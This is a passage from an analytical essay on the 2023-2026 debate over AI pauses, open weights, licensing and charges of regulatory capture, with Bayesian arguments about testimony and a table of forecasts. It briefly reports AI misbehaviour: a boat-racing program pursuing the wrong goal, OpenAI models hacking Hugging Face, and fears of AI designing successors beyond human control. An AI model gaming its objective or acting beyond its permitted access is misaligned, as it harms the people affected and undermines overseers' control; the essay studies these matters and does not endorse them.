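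How serious this is depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If the computing power available for the largest training run kept doubling every six months, it would double once during a six-month pause and twenty times during a ten-year moratorium, an increase of about a millionfold. The millionfold figure is surely too high, because much of the growth has come from companies spending more, and they would have less reason to buy chips they could not use. Hassabis's example is therefore a good argument against a long halt that does not restrict hardware, but a poor one against the six-month minimum the letter asked for.

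Hassabis has remained pessimistic about agreement between countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety, he said rules work only when most nations accept them and pointed to the record on climate change (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). These objections are a strong reply to claim 4, that training beyond GPT-4 should stop at once, but they do not address the claims about danger, and Hassabis did not think they did.

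### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had joined Lazar and Narayanan in replying to the extinction statement, made a much fuller argument for openness that July. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, began by reviewing *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a group that included many people with ties to OpenAI and Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. (The essay's web address suggests November, but Howard dated it 10 July, and Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) linked to it that month.)

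Howard considered two futures. In one, AI stops improving before it can threaten society. Licensing would then be unnecessary and might protect some established companies from competition, which he thought people could live with. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. This is the future that worried the signatories, and Howard argued that licensing would be most dangerous there:

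1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it.
2. The only way to rule out misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow, controlled service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.
3. People who have the full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of people who have only the service.
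4. Everyone who wants power will therefore try to get a full model. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford the $100 million or so that GPT-4 may have cost. Others could use bribery, blackmail or theft, because weights are only numbers and easy to copy.
5. The technology ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone else lacks the means to resist them. In the past, such large differences in power have led to violence and subjugation.

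The essay's title refers to the Enlightenment, when, in Howard's account, societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. He asked what would happen if everyone also had "the full power of AI". He argued that some would abuse it, but that most people are not malicious, and that experts in computer security and biological weapons could all use the best models to find and counter threats.

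He proposed rules for risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, and legal liability for people who do harm with a model. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need an audit first. In April 2024, he added that if the makers of general-purpose tools were held liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would be able to build them (quoted in Willison, 2024).

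The argument has a considerable advantage over LeCun's and Ng's, because it would still hold if AI proved as powerful as the signatories feared. Some of its steps are too strong, though. Step 2 follows only if the aim is to make misuse impossible. Governments license drugs and aircraft without guaranteeing that nobody will be harmed, and a company that watches for misuse and blocks some of it has reduced the risk.

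Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers have to run a model to train and test it, and a model that can operate other computers can do damage at that stage, before any rule about applications would apply.

He also thought limits on training were unenforceable. The chips that train AI are the same kind that run computer games, and the world's gaming machines had more computing capacity than its AI systems. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, so an effective limit would require surveillance of everybody's computer. Surveillance that broad would threaten privacy. But home connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, which makes the largest models very hard to train this way. A government could instead monitor big data centres and accept that some smaller projects would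 escape.

Howard argued that weights are easy to steal and that many organisations can train their own, yet he also feared that a few companies would monopolise them. These views are consistent because he expected models to spread to criminals, governments and large companies, but not to the law-abiding public. This argument is probably the most original part of his essay. Bengio and Hendrycks also feared concentrated power, but they trusted public oversight to contain it. Howard thought that a licensing board with the final say over who could build the strongest AI might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

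### Can society defend itself?

The main reply to Howard is that nobody can recall released weights, and that defenders may need more time than attackers. His best examples come from software, where openness has a good record. Anyone who finds a flaw in an open program can report it, a volunteer can write a fix, and users around the world can install it within days. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, test, manufacture and distribute, and a virus can spread in the meantime.

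Howard recognised part of this problem. He reasoned that an AI clever enough to find a weak point in society's infrastructure is also clever enough to warn people about it. He said that if machines that print DNA turned out to be dangerous, securing all of them would be "a big job", but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting all the world's computers. That comparison is fair, but finding a weakness can take far less time than repairing it, and an open release gives attackers and defenders access to the model at the same time.

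Bengio's argument for restricting access implies that wide access would have to improve the defences greatly to be as safe as narrow access. A million users would, on average, give a thousand times as many catastrophic orders as a thousand similar users. If the defences stop half of the resulting attacks when access is narrow, they would have to stop about 99.95 percent when it is wide to keep the risk the same.

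Howard could reply that the thousand people would not be a random sample, because he argues that licensing gives access disproportionately to those who want power or are willing to steal. If each of them is a thousand times as likely as an ordinary person to misuse the model, they will give as many catastrophic orders, on average, as a million ordinary users, and the restriction will achieve nothing. His assumption is fairly plausible if the catastrophe is somebody seizing political power, but much less plausible if it is an engineered pandemic, which would endanger ambitious people too.

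Both sides also worried about irreversible mistakes. Howard warned that licensing might be impossible to reverse once it had made a few companies rich and powerful. But a released model cannot be recalled, while a legislature can repeal a law and a developer can later release a model it has withheld. This favours caution about any single release, unless withholding models makes their owners powerful enough to block a repeal. A developer could also give a dangerous model to trusted defenders first, but somebody would have to decide whom to trust, which was Howard's complaint about licensing.

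### The Mozilla statement

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, coordinated a shorter defence of openness, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It eventually gathered 1,821 signatures, including those of LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and LAION's Jitsev. The signers borrowed the extinction statement's language, declaring that openness, transparency and broad access should be "a global priority".

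They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against society-wide harm. That is a reasonable criticism of anyone who would leave safety to the companies, but Bengio and Hendrycks had asked for public oversight. The statement also contains no evidence about the difficult case of a model whose release would help attackers more than defenders.

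The signers acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing did not commit anyone to publishing every model's weights. Bruce Schneier, who had signed the extinction statement with reservations, also signed this one.

### Self-improving AI and the export controls of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems were getting close to designing their own successors and argued that the world should have the option of a temporary pause (*Anthropic ships Fable 5, the model it just warned us about*, 2026). Five days later it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, but withdrew this policy by 10 June after researchers protested (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

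Howard accused Anthropic of choosing "the opposite of the safe path", because it could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that the leading lab should not use its best model to work on frontier AI, but that everyone else should have access to it. He said the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

That does not follow, because a lab in second place could use the best model to build a better one. Howard's rule would prevent one company from gaining a large lead, but it would not slow development at the frontier. His complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, since a company that fears self-improving AI cannot easily justify reserving the work for itself. He added that he did not want to slow self-improvement at all, and would rather "open it up and democratize it". This extends his 2023 argument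 to the technology the signatories feared most, and would mean that any future pause had to cover many more developers.

Two days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The episode gave customers a good reason to want models that nobody could take away. It also supports Ng's 2023 claim that governments could make companies shut down their servers, at least in the case of closed models.

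### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's answer

On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington discussed restricting such models. On 24 July, American companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had about 25 signers on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*) and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, signed over the first weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

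The companies repeated much of Howard's argument. Relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", they wrote, and defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought this was no reason to prohibit open weights and wanted protections against "real and demonstrated harms". That approach works if the first demonstrated harm is small enough to learn from, as is also true of LeCun's comparison to early cars.

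Their economic case is stronger, but limited. They wanted organisations to keep the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised models for everything else, so most of the benefits they described would survive a limit on releasing only the most dangerous models. The companies asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared data and tools, but not to create the public laboratory that LAION had wanted.

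Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, because such a rule is unlikely to cover them.

Amodei disagreed with the companies about defence, and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. In his example, a sufficiently capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He was slightly unfair in saying that the companies thought openness "necessarily" helps, because they had written that AI safety "may depend" on it. But they had also stated flatly that open models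 broaden defensive capability, and they did not answer his example.

He proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This is fairer than a ban, because each model would be judged on its test results and small models would be exempt. But a company whose closed model proved dangerous could add safeguards and monitor its customers, while users of an open model could remove the safeguards. Howard had written in 2023 that an open model could never offer the same guarantees as an identical closed one. Unless researchers find safeguards that survive modification, which Amodei thought possible, mandatory testing could work as a licensing system for the strongest open models.

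Testing would also face the difficulty Hassabis had seen in the pause. An American test could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in China. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped China would take part because biological weapons threaten it too.

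## The charge of hidden motives and the evidence on it

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from safety tests that developers of open models would struggle to pass. Open-model advocates had been pointing to conflicts of interest like this since 2023, and some thought these conflicts explained the warnings. At its strongest, the charge is that AI executives say their products may threaten humanity, keep building them, and propose remedies they can afford but their competitors can't. On this view, people should distrust the warnings much as they would distrust a drug company's warnings about generic pills.

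Critics have suggested at least four ways to gain:

- **Advertising.** A product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a product worth buying.
- **Regulatory capture.** Established firms shape the rules, such as licensing, so that the rules protect them from competitors.
- **Catching up.** A pause lets companies that are behind close the gap with the leader.
- **Distraction.** Talk of extinction keeps reporters and regulators away from harms that the companies are already causing.

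These accounts of hidden motives are hard to reconcile, so evidence for one may count against another. OpenAI led the field in March 2023 and could only lose from a pause that helped others catch up. A company that wanted to keep regulators away would be unwise to ask them for a licensing system.

### Baptists and bootleggers

A week after the extinction statement appeared, Andreessen (2023) made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 model of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the American prohibition of alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers gained from it because it closed the legal bars and shops that competed with them. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who really believe AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would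 make more money if regulation shielded them from competition. In his account, the Baptists' moral case helps the executives get that regulation.

Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. The banks' growth is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the law made them larger.

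The model is more careful than an accusation that everybody is lying. It allows for sincere scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, and Andreessen said that it applies "even when the Baptists are right". It is therefore a warning about claim 5, that AI needs new oversight, but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition had no bearing on whether alcohol caused liver disease.

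Andreessen then weakened his case by applying it too broadly. He wrote that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering panic was probably a bootlegger. By that standard, a cardiologist who warns about heart disease also has a hidden motive. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, found that its link about universities paying people to attack AI led to a Stanford project on AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

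Andreessen had a different explanation for people who build AI while warning about it. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He also compared believers in AI risk to an apocalyptic cult.

He conceded that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he also made arguments about the danger itself. He wrote that because AI is not alive, it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. That is a poor argument, since OpenAI's boat-racing program was not alive either and still pursued the wrong goal. He made a better point by asking what observation would prove the fear wrong and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. Neither of the 2023 documents answers either question. He also agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile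 governments to do bad things, which concedes part of the signatories' case about misuse. He thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it, and he wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

On a podcast that July, Andreessen said big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers". When Fortune (2023) asked which companies he meant, his firm declined to give examples.

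### LeCun's accusations from 2023 to 2026

On 29 October 2023, three days before the British government's AI summit, LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. He was replying to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, whom he accused, along with Hinton and Bengio, of "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research, according to DailyAI. LeCun feared that a few companies in China and on the American west coast would end up controlling what everyone reads and sees. He divided the signatories much as Andreessen had, into mistaken scientists and executives who stood to gain.

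Hassabis told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture (NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*). An executive would say this whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence.

Critics later focused the accusation on Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A month later, Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack, and a US senator expressed concern. LeCun told the senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

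LeCun's account of Amodei changed between October and November 2026. On 1 October, Forlini quoted him calling Amodei deluded and describing the executives' talk of extinction as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". On 22 November, he wrote that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had always been to hype the dangers so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control", according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a deluded man can also want control, but only the second accuses Amodei of bad faith.

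OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, when Amodei was one of its senior researchers, and withheld the full version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell later asked how credible the model's writing was on a ten-point scale. The full version scored 6.91, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had released that August, scored 6.72, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). The small difference suggests that OpenAI was too cautious. Its decision to withhold the model is weak evidence of a plan to outlaw open models, because OpenAI was not yet selling a language model and published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019.

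LeCun was commenting on a video of Amodei, which 凤凰网 dates to a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei told the senators that developers lose control of a model once they release it openly, and that this was a very dangerous path. The testimony alone doesn't show whether he wanted to eliminate open competitors or was honestly afraid of open models, because someone with either motive would say the same thing.

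### When a motive matters

A motive can make someone likely to give a warning whether or not it is true. That weakens the warning as testimony, because the value of testimony depends on how much more likely a person is to give it when it is true than when it is false. The motive has no bearing on whether the person's arguments are sound.

Some illustrative numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a serious danger exists. An executive who gains from warning about it would do so with 80 percent probability if the danger is real, and with 60 percent probability if it isn't. When the warning comes, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

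(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13.

The table compares the executive with an expert who has no stake in the matter and an employee who loses money by speaking out.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Your belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains by it | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Disinterested expert | 60% | 20% | 25% |
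| Employee who loses by it | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The executive's warning is weak evidence of danger. It would be no evidence at all only if he were equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real, and even then it would not be evidence of safety.

The example also shows why a long list of names can mislead. Three disinterested warnings would raise the probability from 10 percent to 75 percent if each expert had reached the conclusion independently. But people who sign the same sentence after reading the same arguments, and perhaps after seeing who else has signed, have not reached it independently. The extinction statement's 350 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than 350 independent opinions would be, even if every signatory was honest.

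The charge of hidden motives would seriously weaken claim 6 if most of the credible witnesses gained from their warnings. It would weaken the claim much less if many of them gained nothing, and least if some lost by speaking out.

### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence about the pause letter's ordinary signatories comes from Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students who surveyed them that spring. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

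Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

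The signatories of the pause letter mainly wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious, others wanted to alert regulators, and many wanted the public to take notice. Their worries included false information, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and poor treatment of content moderators. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, argued that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

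These answers suggest that the participants were not planning to profit from a pause, since few of them expected one. They also suggest that these signatories, at least, were not trying to distract from present harms, since many had signed to draw attention to them. But the answers make the pause letter weaker evidence of concern about extinction, because a critic who says that the signatories did not really believe in the apocalypse is right about most of this group, though their motives were hardly sinister.

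The study was a class project with a small, self-selected sample. About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and people from MIT were easier to reach. Each interviewee also approved how the students represented them, and someone who had signed for money would be unlikely to tell two students. The study covers only the pause letter, and it cannot rule out hidden motives on the part of the letter's most famous signatory.

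Elon Musk had a motive for a pause. Nevada's company records show that he incorporated X.AI on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. He announced the company that July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have let xAI build up to that level while OpenAI waited. Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

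Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, though, so he did not invent the fear to help his new company. He may have both feared AI and wanted to catch up. In September 2026, he said that when many people from his competitors Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*).

The catching-up theory also predicts that people at companies behind OpenAI would have supported a pause. Yet LeCun opposed it, even though Meta was well behind and would have been one of the main beneficiaries. Hassabis, whose company was also behind, declined to sign the pause letter.

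### Danger as advertising

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summarised the advertising theory as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough to run a business's workflow. He thought this and the other motive stories were "clearly false".

The theory has some basis. OpenAI got a lot of publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and customers might well infer from a warning that a product is powerful. But if talk of extinction were an obvious way to sell AI, more sellers would use it. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its products, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. He advertised AI by comparing it to the industrial revolution. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, consistently dismissed the danger. The companies that talked most about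 extinction had founders who had thought about it for years.

In 2026 the danger of AI became bad for business. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost weeks of sales because of the June export controls, and that the US government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Executives in 2023 may not have foreseen this, so it is weak evidence of their motives at the time. But the advertising theory poorly explains why companies kept issuing warnings after losing weeks of sales.

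### Scientists and former employees

Alexander's main reply to the charge was that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as the people inside them. He cited a 2024 paper in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

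This survey is the most important evidence against the motive charge, because most of the people surveyed would gain nothing from a licensing system. It also contradicts the claim, which Ng endorsed in June 2023, that a large, quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the fear. However, the survey question combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive, and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. Being good at building AI also does not make somebody good at forecasting its effects. The figures Alexander gives do not compare academics with company staff, so they show that outsiders are worried but not that they are "just as" worried.

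Alexander also pointed to people who gave something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up even more, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

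Such people resemble the employee in the last row of the table, whose warning is hard to explain by a financial motive. But they are not a random sample, because people who leave over safety get into the news, while thousands of colleagues who are less worried, or worried but willing to stay, do not. Their resignations are good evidence of their sincerity but weaker evidence of what the typical expert thinks.

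Coxon's account is also evidence against the idea of a corporate plot. Forlini reported that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said staff at the two companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was accusing his former employer of recklessness, so he had no obvious reason to flatter his colleagues.

### Warnings older than the companies

Several executives were giving these warnings before they had anything to sell. Alexander reproduced part of a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a debate about the risks of superintelligence. Amodei took part in the debate two years before OpenAI was founded, when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, he said that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, feared an arms race between AI developers, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

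That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually work with an international body. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. The story shows that people within the same company had different motives.

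Altman's warnings are also old. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and in February of that year he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. About a week later he called on governments to regulate it.

A worry from 2013 or 2015 cannot have begun as a way to protect 2023 products. But an old belief can become useful later, and people are usually slow to question beliefs they profit from. The early dates may also weaken the signatories' case, because if Amodei was already worried in 2013, his worry did not come from what he later saw inside an AI lab. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful were unusually likely both to found AI companies and to fear AI. The agreement among the leaders of those companies may therefore partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

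David Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, made a related argument in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), a month before Alexander's essay. He wrote that the warnings were not "just marketing hype" and that lab employees believed what they were saying. But he saw no reason for anyone else to believe it, because nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same intellectual movement, the Rationalists. If Karpf is right, the experts are honest but their opinions are not independent, so a reader should be cautious about counting each opinion as separate evidence.

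That objection is stronger than the one Alexander set out to refute, and his evidence of sincerity does not answer it. The academics' survey responses partly answer it, since more than half of the researchers at the main AI conferences are unlikely to belong to one small movement. LeCun repeated the charge of bad faith in a November post, five weeks after Alexander's essay, without explaining why Amodei had been worried in 2013.

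### What the companies asked for

A chief executive who sincerely fears AI can still propose rules that suit the company, perhaps without noticing, so sincerity also doesn't settle the question of regulatory capture. The way to test this version of the charge is to examine the proposed rules.

Altman made the most famous licensing proposal on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. He told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Andreessen and LeCun feared this kind of barrier, and OpenAI could have met the costs of complying more easily than almost any other developer. But Altman also said the rules should not slow down smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller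 scale.

Whether a rule creates a cartel depends heavily on how much a model must cost to train before the rule applies. Suppose certifying a model costs $5 million. That adds 1 percent to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, and it doubles the cost of one that took $5 million. If the threshold lies between the two, the small developer pays nothing. The main losers would then be well-funded companies that want to release very large models openly, such as Meta in 2023. That would hurt open-model advocates, but it would not destroy every start-up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's 2026 proposal on the ground that only rich companies could afford independent testing, but it overlooks that Amodei wanted to exempt small models. The objection would become much stronger if legislators later lowered the threshold or if the cost of training a powerful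 model fell below it.

OpenAI was less keen on rules it had not designed. In June 2023, Time reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 it opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then gave it cautious support, while Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. If OpenAI had simply wanted expensive rules that kept small competitors out, one might expect it to have supported the bill. Its record looks more like that of a company that wants light rules for itself, which is self-interested but not capture in Andreessen's sense.

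Anthropic comes closest to having a record of asking for regulation, but the bill it drafted is surprisingly mild. In October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill Congress was already considering. Anthropic's draft would not require organisations that evaluate models to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

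A company that wanted the state to ban its open competitors would not make it so hard for the government to block a model. The draft better supports a different suspicion, that Anthropic warns of catastrophe and then asks for modest limits on its own work. Legum made this criticism in September, after Amodei called for a slowdown. He called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. The remedies had some substance, since Amodei had proposed common safety standards, limits on the pace of progress, and nearly the same access for outside evaluators as for employees. But most of them depended on other companies or on governments.

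Hassabis's plan deserves more suspicion on this point. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and said that the heads of the other major labs agreed at a high level, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, and the brokers pay for it. An AI version could draw on the industry's expertise, which governments often lack, but it could also let the largest companies write the rules for everyone else. Andreessen's argument holds up best here, because this could happen even if everyone acted in good faith.

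### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day and later passed 1,300. According to Nolan, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of safety Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the frontier of automated AI research. They feared that AI systems would begin to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

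The statement came about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause yet but wanted the option of one.

It is difficult to read this statement as an attack on open models, because the tools would apply to the most advanced AI research, which the signatories' own employers were doing. Zhao's signature is also notable because nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the extinction statement. But signing required little sacrifice, since this statement did not ask any company to slow down, and a slowdown that froze everyone in place would leave the current leaders ahead. The statement is reasonable evidence that concern had spread through competing companies, but only modest evidence of what those companies would give up.

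### The accusers' interests

The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that technology companies on both sides were lobbying hard for rules that favoured them. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because OpenAI might profit from them should therefore discount some of the reassurance too. Suppose somebody who gains by denying a serious danger would do so with 80 percent probability when it is unreal and 60 percent when it is real. Their denial would lower the same illustrative 10 percent belief in the danger only to about 8 percent. A denial from a disinterested expert, for whom the probabilities are 60 and 20 percent, would lower it to about 4 percent.

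Andreessen had the most obvious stake. His firm, a16z, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. He asked governments to leave start-ups and open-source developers alone, and he ended his essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" people who build AI. The firm still cites the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to explain why it built its own political programme. The reasoning that would make a researcher a bootlegger for earning a salary would also apply to Andreessen's investments.

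LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025. In July 2024, Zuckerberg explained that open release suited Meta because the company did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which Alexander describes as a $3 billion company. AMI Labs will benefit if investors conclude that language models are a dead end.

There is also good evidence that LeCun means what he says. He and Zador published their argument about dominance in 2019, more than three years before LLaMA, although Meta's laboratory was already known for sharing its research. He has also defended access to a competitor's closed products. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he compared the restriction to banning the printing press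 and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The restriction hurt a company he regularly attacks, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for his objection.

Hugging Face earns money from services built around the open models it hosts, and investors valued it at $4.5 billion in August 2023. But Luccioni and Mitchell, who worked there, had asked companies to disclose more about their models, a smaller request than Hugging Face's financial interest in open models would suggest. Mitchell had also lost a job over her views when Google dismissed her in 2021, during the dispute that followed the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

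Some advocates of openness had little to gain from it, and the same is true of some advocates of caution. LAION's volunteers mostly had no company to protect, and Narayanan was a professor at Princeton. Discounting Andreessen's views as self-interested does not answer their worry about concentrated power, just as discounting Altman's does not answer Hinton's and Bengio's warnings.

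## How the 2023 forecasts have fared

By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check several forecasts from each side. AI became capable sooner than the sceptics expected, at least in mathematics and programming, although AGI has not arrived. There have also been small failures to control AI, which the companies concerned admit. Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction remains unsettled.

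| Forecast | Who and when | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI "maybe", after "the next 30 or 50 years" | Ng, April 2023 | Still open, but probably far too slow |
| Language models "can't really plan" | LeCun, April 2023 | False of today's models |
| AI escape is implausible "for decades or maybe centuries" | Ng, April 2023 | Not refuted, but its main support has weakened |
| OpenAI's lead is "not going to last" | LeCun, April 2023 | Right |
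| If research slows, companies and states will "make advancements in the dark" | LAION, 29 March 2023 | Companies did so without a slowdown |
| AI is "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | Right about much intellectual work |
| Nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the most powerful systems | Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | Right about reliable control |
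| Labs are in an "out-of-control race" | Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | The race has continued, with little coordination |

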